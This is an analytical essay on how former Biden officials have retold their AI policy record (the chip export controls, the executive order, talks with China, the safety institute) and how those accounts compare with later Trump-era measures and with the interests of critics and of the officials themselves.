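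Nobody has published notes, an agenda or a recording of the meetings. Horowitz attended and helped tell the first version, so the story does not depend entirely on Andreessen, but the two are business partners with the same interests. The Washington Examiner's columnist conceded that the account was "just one man's perspective" but found it credible, mostly because of her low opinion of the Democratic Party.

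In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks was a private investor in May 2024, and he offered no new evidence about the meetings. Two days before his post, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, which gave the White House a reason to revive an old story. After Sacks's post, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the agenda Andreessen described. The group couldn't have known this, because nobody has publicly identified the officials who made the remarks.

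### Open Philanthropy and the staff from Georgetown

Cruz objected to who wrote the policy. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, he said there were "reasonable concerns" that staff on loan from outside organisations were serving those organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were using these staff to steer policy from the inside.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence and draws on records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which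 lets agencies borrow experts from universities and other institutions.

CSET, where Buchanan worked, got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In early 2021 Moskovitz became a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, so he stood to gain if government policy favoured Anthropic.

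The records do not show that Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Examiner quoted no document in which a donor asked for a policy or Buchanan sought a donor's approval. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, and the Examiner's reporters pointed out that the ties alone didn't prove that CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

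The dates also make it unlikely that the policy was simply a result of Anthropic's influence. Buchanan published his argument for treating computing power as a source of national advantage in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. When the chip controls came out in October 2022, Anthropic had not yet released a product. The controls may have helped it later by holding back Chinese competitors, but they helped every other American developer too. Nvidia had the most at stake, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that large companies, "Nvidia chief amongst them", had been unhappy with the policy.

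The Examiner connected the controls to Anthropic by saying that the company had urged Trump to keep them and that his administration "ultimately rescinded the rule". In 2025, Trump's officials withdrew the diffusion rule from Biden's last week in office, not the October 2022 controls. Anthropic's support for export controls in 2025 is also poor evidence of what motivated officials three years earlier.

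It is harder to dismiss the weaker complaint that a foundation, by funding a research centre, can increase the number of people who hold a certain view and make them easier for a new administration to find. Two other members of Buchanan's White House group, Chhabra and Khan, had also worked at CSET. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that after the group had settled on chips, Matheny asked how many other opportunities like it there were. None of this is improper, but it means that Open Philanthropy's money probably did affect American policy by helping to train several of the people who made it.

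Buchanan's own account makes this easier to believe. He has said with pride that a small group with shared convictions persuaded a reluctant government to act. Critics describe the same group as a network that one donor paid for. If the group was as important as Buchanan says, it matters where its members came from and who had supported their work.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked the RAND Corporation, which Matheny now runs, for his comments but reported no reply. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

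Buchanan has also rejected the broader charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. He told Klein that the leading companies didn't know the order's reporting requirement was coming and that not all of them were thrilled by it. He said they seldom lobbied for particular policies, and mostly told the White House to prepare for very powerful AI and asked for help with electricity. The requirement applied only to the biggest developers, so it wasn't the kind of rule that companies sometimes welcome because it burdens their smaller rivals more.

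Sacks has made the same charge against Anthropic, accusing its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A Semafor columnist called this a convenient line for the White House and judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believed their warnings. A company can be sincere and still profit from a rule, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good.

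### Do safety rules slow a technology down?

In July 2024, Horowitz said that Europe's precautionary approach had eliminated almost all innovation there. Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, complaining that such gatherings were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" about new technology. Klein played Vance's remarks to Buchanan and asked for his response.

Buchanan said he agreed with much of the speech, including its emphasis on workers and American leadership, but he disagreed with the idea that safety and opportunity are fundamentally opposed. He returned to the example of the early American railways, which he said officials had studied closely and discussed with Biden. He said crashes had put people off train travel until the railways adopted air brakes, a standard track width, and block signalling, which prevents two trains from being on the same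 stretch of track at once. Some of these changes were unpopular at the time, but Buchanan argued that they had made the railway system of the late 1800s possible.

Part of this is sound engineering. A train that can stop quickly can safely travel faster, and signals let more trains share a line. But the country already had more than 160,000 miles of railway when Congress required air brakes in 1893, so the accidents can't have discouraged passengers and investors much. The standard track width was mainly a commercial improvement, because it let wagons run from one company's track to another's without unloading. The railways are better evidence that an industry can grow under safety rules than that it needs them to grow.

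Klein replied with the example of nuclear power, which also had extraordinary promise and which countries also wanted to lead in. A series of accidents then frightened the public, though most of them killed few people. Supporters of nuclear power believe that regulators responded by strangling the industry "in the crib". Klein expected things to "go wrong" and "go weird" as AI systems took on more work, though he wasn't saying that the same had already happened to AI. He wanted to know what kind of oversight would let people carry on after such moments.

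Buchanan called this "a profound question" and pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which he said was meant to bring technical expertise into the government before anyone decided on rules. He had already accepted that some regulation goes too far and stifles a technology.

He could also have used part of Klein's example to support his own position. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did much to turn Americans against nuclear power, and better training and equipment might have prevented it. But nuclear power had been under strict federal control from the beginning, and that didn't prevent the accident or the public reaction. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors for several years before 1979, partly because of their cost, so regulation wasn't the only cause of the industry's decline.

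The engineers who fitted air brakes understood the problem they were solving. In 2023 nobody had an equally reliable way to stop an AI model from deceiving its users or helping to make a weapon. The railway example therefore supports research and testing, which is close to what the administration chose, more than it supports a detailed set of rules.

It is also hard to find anything Biden's officials did that slowed American AI companies much. The order's main binding requirement for developers was to share information. Klein's larger complaint was that the administration had done too little. He thought the real disagreement with Vance was cultural. Biden's officials talked a lot about what might go wrong, while Trump's preferred to deal with problems after they occurred.

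Vance's criticism is stronger on drug testing, where Klein made the same point. If AI soon proposes many more new drugs, the bottleneck will be the slow process of testing them on animals and people, and Klein saw no serious preparation for this. Buchanan basically agreed. He said officials had begun to discuss clinical trials in 2023 and 2024, but he named no change that followed.

### Where the narrators work now

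Klein told his listeners that Buchanan was worth hearing partly because no AI company was paying him to say the technology was coming. That was no longer quite true by the end of 2025, when Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other companies. He disclosed this to ChinaTalk while discussing an Anthropic paper, and said he had no part in it.

Sacks was right that some of Biden's AI officials had gone to Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra now leads its national security policy work, according to a report on the website of radio station WFMD. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, also joined the company after leaving government in 2025. But Anthropic also employs policy staff with Republican backgrounds, and in February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

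Reed's stories about social media and deepfakes help justify his current work at Common Sense Media. Sullivan told Axios as he was leaving office that he wanted to work on managing AI in the private sector, and he later took a professorship at Harvard, according to The Cognitive Revolution. His warning that the next few years could bring catastrophe may be right, but it also made his experience more valuable. Sullivan and Buchanan could both serve under another Democratic president, and former officials who hope to return have good reason not to embarrass the people they worked for.

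The officials' critics have interests as well. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and he and his wife were early investors in The Free Press, which published the Weiss interview, as the outlet's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* disclosed. He told Weiss that he had helped interview candidates for the new administration. He also sat on Meta's board for years, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* described as hard to reconcile with his defence of small companies. In 2025 his firm backed a $100 million political campaign against stricter AI laws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025).

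Staff also moved between Andreessen's firm and the government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz in November 2024 and became an AI adviser in Trump's White House, where he stayed until June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks such moves. Anyone who doubts Biden's policy because of links to Anthropic's investors has a similar reason to doubt Trump's.

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. A neutral witness would assert it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. Their assertion multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, which raises the chance that the claim is true from 50 to about 89 per cent. A witness who gains from the claim might assert it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false.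 Their assertion multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent.

Andreessen's report of what officials told him deserves much less weight because he gains from it and nobody outside his firm has confirmed it. Buchanan's statement that AI companies didn't ask for the reporting requirement also deserves much less weight, because he now advises one of them, Anthropic. That role barely weakens his claim to have seen the importance of computing power early, because he wrote about it in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

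## How have the accounts changed since the order was revoked?

Since Trump revoked the order, Sullivan and Buchanan have spoken mainly about the chip controls and have grown more confident that they understood AI early. In their last weeks in office, the officials had listed a broader set of achievements, including civil rights measures, agreements with allies and voluntary testing. Sullivan has also admitted that he didn't plan for a successor who would loosen the chip controls. The rapid progress the officials expected has largely happened, but there is much less evidence that their policies were adequate for it.

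### The last week in office

Over four days in January 2025, Prabhakar, Biden and Sullivan publicly described quite different dangers that AI might pose to the country. Prabhakar spoke first, on 14 January, at her last public event in the job. According to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025), she warned of a future with biased lending and policing, constant surveillance, and so much fraud that people stop trusting what they see. The achievements she named were rules that make banks explain why they turned down a loan, make health care providers check diagnostic systems for discrimination, and forbid the use of AI to impersonate a business or agency. None of these rules concerned the most powerful models. Her account had hardly changed since 2023.

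The next evening, in *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*, Biden (2025) listed what his administration had done on jobs, infrastructure, drug prices, gun safety, veterans' benefits and new chip factories, but he mentioned no AI policy. Later in the speech he warned about a "tech-industrial complex", a phrase he modelled on Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", and then discussed AI as another danger. He said that without safeguards AI could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and security, and that America, not China, must lead in the technology.

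Biden's farewell address did not mention the order, the companies' commitments or the export controls. The speech had to leave out a great deal, and he may have seen little point in praising an order that his successor had promised to revoke. But he did mention the chip factories, so whoever drafted the speech apparently thought AI policy would do little for his reputation with the general public.

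Two days after the address, Sullivan told Axios by phone that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. The headline of the Axios column puts "catastrophic" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in the column's quotations from him. His strongest quoted warning is that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". He also said he was not "an AI doomer" and that Trump should try to agree on a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president.

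On the call, Sullivan said there would have to be "a new model of relationship" between the companies and the government, and that some of the smartest people he knew were still working out what it should be. It might consist of rules and some government support, he said, or it might be "something more ambitious". He was in effect conceding that neither the commitments, by then 18 months old, nor the order, nearly 15 months old, had settled how the government should deal with private companies that had so much power.

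### What Buchanan emphasised before and after

Buchanan's account is the easiest to compare because he gave two long interviews on the same subjects about a year apart, to CSIS in December 2024 and to ChinaTalk in late 2025. When CSIS asked how the administration's policy had developed, he began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he called probably its first big public step, and then went through the chip controls, the order and the National Security Memorandum. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, said a speaker on an earlier panel thought the Blueprint and the order read as though a different administration had written them. Buchanan replied that the documents were consistent and that the same people had written all of them. He can't be quite right about who wrote them, since he credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson's team, and she had left government 20 months before the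 memorandum came out.

A year later, he began his answer to ChinaTalk with computing power and national security, and most of the conversation stayed there. This is partly because the podcast is about China and technology. But Trump had also revoked the order by then, while the chip controls still had supporters in both parties. A former official who wants to influence the current government has good reason to talk about those of his policies it might keep.

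Buchanan's account of the allies changed more clearly. In December 2024, he said that the way the Netherlands and Japan had joined in restricting chipmaking equipment would "more than anything" be a legacy the team was proud of. By late 2025, he was saying he would have moved faster and more aggressively on equipment. He could be proud of the agreement and still wish it had been tougher. But in 2024 he was speaking for a government that still needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so the later answer is probably closer to what he had thought all along.

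Buchanan was also more careful in office about what his colleagues had believed. Allen asked him whether he had seen in October 2022 that larger and more general models were on the way. Buchanan pointed to what he had published before joining the government, but said he did not want to speak for others because he had not had that conversation with them. In the later interview, he said the whole group had arrived with convictions about computing power. The two statements are compatible, since someone could think computing power was important without expecting anything like today's models. But someone who has heard only the later interview is likely to credit the group with more foresight than Buchanan claimed for it while in the White House.

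### Sullivan and Prabhakar out of office

Sullivan has become more willing to talk about losing control of AI. In the summer of 2025 he still found existential questions too hard to work on. In January 2026 he wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay published by the University of Melbourne's Asialink, that one could imagine a powerful AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend and threatening "grievous harm to humanity". The next month, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S*, he described a world in which the United States was close to building a self-improving superintelligence. He wanted talks with China to make sure the technology "doesn't get away from us".

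That world was one of eight scenarios in an article he wrote with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration, so he was not predicting it. He was also responding to a technology that had improved a great deal in a year. His change of emphasis seems reasonable, but it makes his recent interviews weak evidence of what worried him in 2023.

In the same PBS interview, Sullivan used Buchanan's railway example to argue that safety rules can speed up a technology. Because the two men make the same argument in the same terms, they are most likely repeating one that the White House worked out.

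Prabhakar has turned from describing what the administration did to criticising what the government has failed to do. In Fast Company's *'Huge red flag'*, she complained that the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions", such as protecting children, and that it made no sense to block state laws while opposing every federal one. The second complaint is aimed at Trump and his allies, but the first also applies to her own time in office, because Congress did not pass the children's privacy law that Biden asked for in 2024. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage* reports that at a Harvard forum she focused instead on the lasting damage she expected from cuts to research.

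### What remains of the achievements

Shortly before leaving office, Buchanan told CSIS that agencies had completed "100 percent" of the order's tasks on time. If so, Trump could not undo that work by canceling the order. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move". But Buchanan must have counted the duty to report on powerful models as complete, although the Commerce Department had not finalized the permanent rule. The repeal removed the basis for that rule, so it was more than symbolic for the few companies that would have had to report.

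**The chip controls** still exist, but Trump has made a large exception. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. According to Nvidia's published figures, the H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, which gives it a score of about 15,800 under the 2022 rule, more than three times the limit of 4,800. It also has more and faster high-bandwidth memory than the H100, and the later controls restricted that type of memory.

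IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* dates the licensing that reopened these sales to January 2026. CSIS's *Export Controls* found that Nvidia then had licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term, because both governments were restricting the trade. It also argued that the controls had pushed China to speed up its effort to make its own chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, argued instead in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that they were working and that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia.

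**The National Security Memorandum** is harder to assess. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that Trump had not discarded it. A few months later, Buchanan, who had worked on the document, told ChinaTalk, "I don't know what the status is now." Biden signed it 88 days before he left office, so agencies had little time to act on it under his administration. A presidential directive stays in force until a president withdraws it, but agencies can ignore it without any announcement. Neither Sullivan nor Buchanan offered evidence that agencies were following the memorandum.

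The new AI staff are difficult to count. Buchanan's figure of probably more than a thousand people covers many agencies over 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, a White House fact sheet put the total at just over 200 for what it called an "AI talent surge". Agencies hired more people in the following months, and Buchanan may have been using a broader definition, but he has not published a breakdown that would explain the fivefold difference.

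Many of these employees may have since left. When the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, it began with people who were new to their jobs, because they had the least legal protection. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he feared the government had "bled a lot of talent" from the intelligence agencies. He named Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had worked with. Nguyen had lost his job after a campaign by the activist Laura Loomer.

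**The talks with China** produced a joint statement in November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan argues that this was harder to get than it looks, because China tends to distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to differ openly with Russia to agree. The two governments had met in Geneva earlier that year for the first session devoted to AI risk, which Sullivan concedes brought no significant results.

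Sullivan's descriptions of the statement vary a little. In his essay, he says it took "more than a year" of negotiation, but he told PBS "nearly a year". He also told PBS that the two countries had agreed to ensure, as a matter of policy, that an AI would never make the decision. But the text he quotes in his essay only affirms a need, without committing either country to any particular action. It also gives neither side a way to check the other's weapons systems, and Sullivan points out that algorithms are much harder to count than warheads. In February 2026 he was urging Trump and Xi to authorise new talks, which suggests that, as far as he knew, the earlier ones had lapsed.

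The AI Safety Institute has lasted better than many people expected, though Sullivan and Buchanan seldom mention it when discussing their legacy. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept its voluntary testing. In 2026 it announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Politico article reprinted by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Buchanan was right when he told CSIS that he didn't see why this work shouldn't have support in both parties.

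### A rollback that the planners left out

In January 2026, The Verge asked Sullivan whether his planning exercises had ever included a scenario in which the private sector's interests won out over the government's. He said the planners "did not factor in the possibility" that the United States would roll back its own export controls, and added that "maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part".

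The Verge's introduction makes the admission sound broader than it was. It places the second quotation directly after a passage about how companies develop AI to make money, unlike the governments that paid for nuclear research. A reader could easily conclude that Sullivan was admitting he had underestimated the profit motive. In the full interview, he was talking only about his assumption that the controls would continue, which he immediately defended. He said the first Trump administration had pursued a similar policy and that many Republicans in Congress were as surprised as he was.

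This defence is only partly convincing. Trump's first administration restricted sales to Huawei, and Biden's officials built on that. But in 2018 Trump also eased a crippling ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE after Xi asked for help. Anyone planning for a second Trump term could have considered that he might bargain over chips too.

Sullivan had also expressed his confidence publicly. In January 2025, according to The Verge, he told Bloomberg that technology executives "by and large" accepted the need for the controls, and that he wasn't worried about Trump making deals with them to loosen the restrictions. Within a year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump to make such a deal. Sullivan has since said, in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), that the controls "should not be up for negotiation", and he later called the H200 decision "nuts". His admission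 deserves more weight than most because he volunteered it and his earlier prediction is on record.

In his essay, Sullivan writes that he worked to make the government "ready for every scenario along the uncertainty spectrum". He meant uncertainty about how far and how fast AI would advance, so this doesn't contradict what he told The Verge. Together, the two statements suggest that his planners considered many ways AI might develop but only one course for American policy. A president can loosen export controls by granting licences. Only Congress could have made that harder, and none of the officials has described asking it to do so.

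### The 2026 measures and the 2023 commitments

Sullivan told The Verge that the Trump administration had "largely abandoned the safety agenda", except for its work on AI and biological weapons. That was a fair summary in January 2026, but it was soon out of date.

That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because of what it might do to computer security. According to the Politico article, the White House considered an order that would require the government to test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said companies might have to prove a model safe "just like an FDA drug". Prabhakar had made a similar comparison between AI and medicine, but the Biden administration never publicly proposed giving the government that power. The order Trump eventually signed kept the testing voluntary.

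The objections to requiring approval before release would have applied equally in 2023, and may help explain why Biden's officials avoided it. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Politico that approval would create a false sense of security, because nobody can study every use of a general-purpose system in a laboratory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it might conflict with the constitutional ban on requiring permission to speak. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, said that many of the worst risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that approval would extend the time when only the company had access. Biden's order was better suited to the risks Toner described than a rule about releases would be, because it required developers to report models they were still training.

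In one case, Trump went further than Biden had. His administration restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). Biden's officials never imposed such a restriction on a particular American model.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026) reported on the first obligations with deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Like the 2023 commitments, the Accord consists of promises that companies made to a president without a law to compel them, but it differs in how compliance will be checked.

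| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven in July 2023, 16 by July 2024 | Six named in December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Deadlines | None | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Outside checks | Experts to test some models; nobody to check the promises as a whole | Auditors whom the companies hire |

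Five of the six companies had also made the 2023 commitments. The sixth, SpaceX, had not, and neither had xAI, which it now owns. The auditors are the most important change, because journalists asked in July 2023 who would check the companies' promises and the White House had no answer. How much the auditors achieve will depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they can publish it, and whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

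None of Biden's former AI officials appears to have commented publicly on the Accord or its deadlines. They could cite it as evidence that their approach was sound, since a president who had called for less regulation, and whose party controlled both houses of Congress, also asked companies for promises. It could also embarrass them, because his administration got companies to agree to deadlines and auditors, and theirs did not.

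That comparison is a little unfair to Biden's officials. By the autumn of 2026 the models were far more capable, and several chief executives were calling for a slower pace. In 2023, few outside organisations had the skills to audit an AI developer, and Biden's officials may not have been able to get auditors in the few weeks they allowed for the negotiations. A deadline would have been easier to get, and the Accord is some evidence that companies will accept dates if the White House insists on them.

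### Did they foresee the pace?

Buchanan's main claim is that his 2021 hypotheses about computing power and national security "have come true", and his 2020 article is good evidence that he held them early. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the interviewer Sebastian Mallaby asked whether the chip controls came before ChatGPT. When he heard that they did, he called it "quite some foresight", since few people outside the AI companies then believed in the scaling laws.

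In March 2025, Buchanan made a more specific forecast about the speed of AI progress, which could be wrong even if the claims about computing power are right. He told Klein he wasn't sure whether AGI would arrive within about four years, but he expected something like it, with great breadth and better-than-human abilities in some fields.

Less than two years later, much of that has happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes supervising AI agents that translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

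Other results show gaps in AI's abilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and the other 2 per cent. So AI is now very broad and in places superhuman, but it isn't yet AGI. His forecast runs until early 2029 and so far looks good.

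If anything, he was too cautious about his specialism. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that AI was starting to find serious flaws in software, but that he didn't want to overhype it and there was "a long way to go". Within months the White House was holding meetings about Mythos. He was less reliable on details than on the general direction. He said that Google's AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply matrices "23% better". According to Google, 23% was the speed-up in one piece of its software, which cut the training time of its models by about 1%.

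Sullivan claims less foresight. He told PBS that his staff had been sending him memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before the Chinese company surprised the world in January 2025. This is plausible, because DeepSeek had published several models by then and specialists were following it. By his account, the memos described a promising company, but he didn't say they led to any decision.

When former officials say that "we" saw AI coming early, the evidence supports the claim only for Buchanan and probably for the small group around him. Reed has said that most of his colleagues did not see it coming, and neither Prabhakar nor Zients has claimed otherwise.

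### Were the policies adequate?

Being right about the pace of AI doesn't show that the administration responded well to it. It makes the response look weaker in one respect. Buchanan's best defence of the chip controls is that they gained time, but a lead in computing power gains less time when AI improves faster.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose American developers have *k* times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* every year. If nothing else changes, Chinese developers can match today's American models after *T* years, where

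*T* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

With a tenfold lead and methods that become three times as efficient each year, *T* is 2.3 ÷ 1.1, or about two years. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, *T* for the same lead is only one year.

The actual gap in 2026 was shorter than either. A TIME article reprinted by Encode put Chinese companies about eight months behind. One reason is copying. Sullivan told PBS about "distillation", in which a company uses the answers of a rival's model to build a similar one. He called a world in which followers catch up easily "totally credible", but he also called computing power the most important ingredient of the AI revolution. These views are compatible, since a small lead may still be worth having, but the easier it is to copy a model, the less the controls achieve by themselves.

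Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* made the opposite criticism, that strict controls might needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market, because AI progress seemed to have plateaued. The proofs and software projects of 2026 show that it had not. The possible loss of sales is still a real cost, but the argument relied on slow progress to make that cost decisive.

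By Buchanan's standard, a country gets no credit for gaining a lead it doesn't use. His group has a reasonable excuse for what happened after January 2025, when others were in charge, but Biden's officials had 27 months in office after the first chip rules. On safety, they left behind a testing body that companies could ignore and a reporting rule that was not yet final.

Toner said it would have been better if the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks had had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, so that it could prepare power companies, hospitals and others. The Trump administration had been in office for more than a year and bears most of the responsibility for the agency's lack of access. Yet if Harris had won the 2024 election and kept the order, the result might have been only somewhat better. The Commerce Department would probably have known that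 Anthropic was training such a model and seen its test results. It could have warned the agency, but the order gave the department no power to delay the release.
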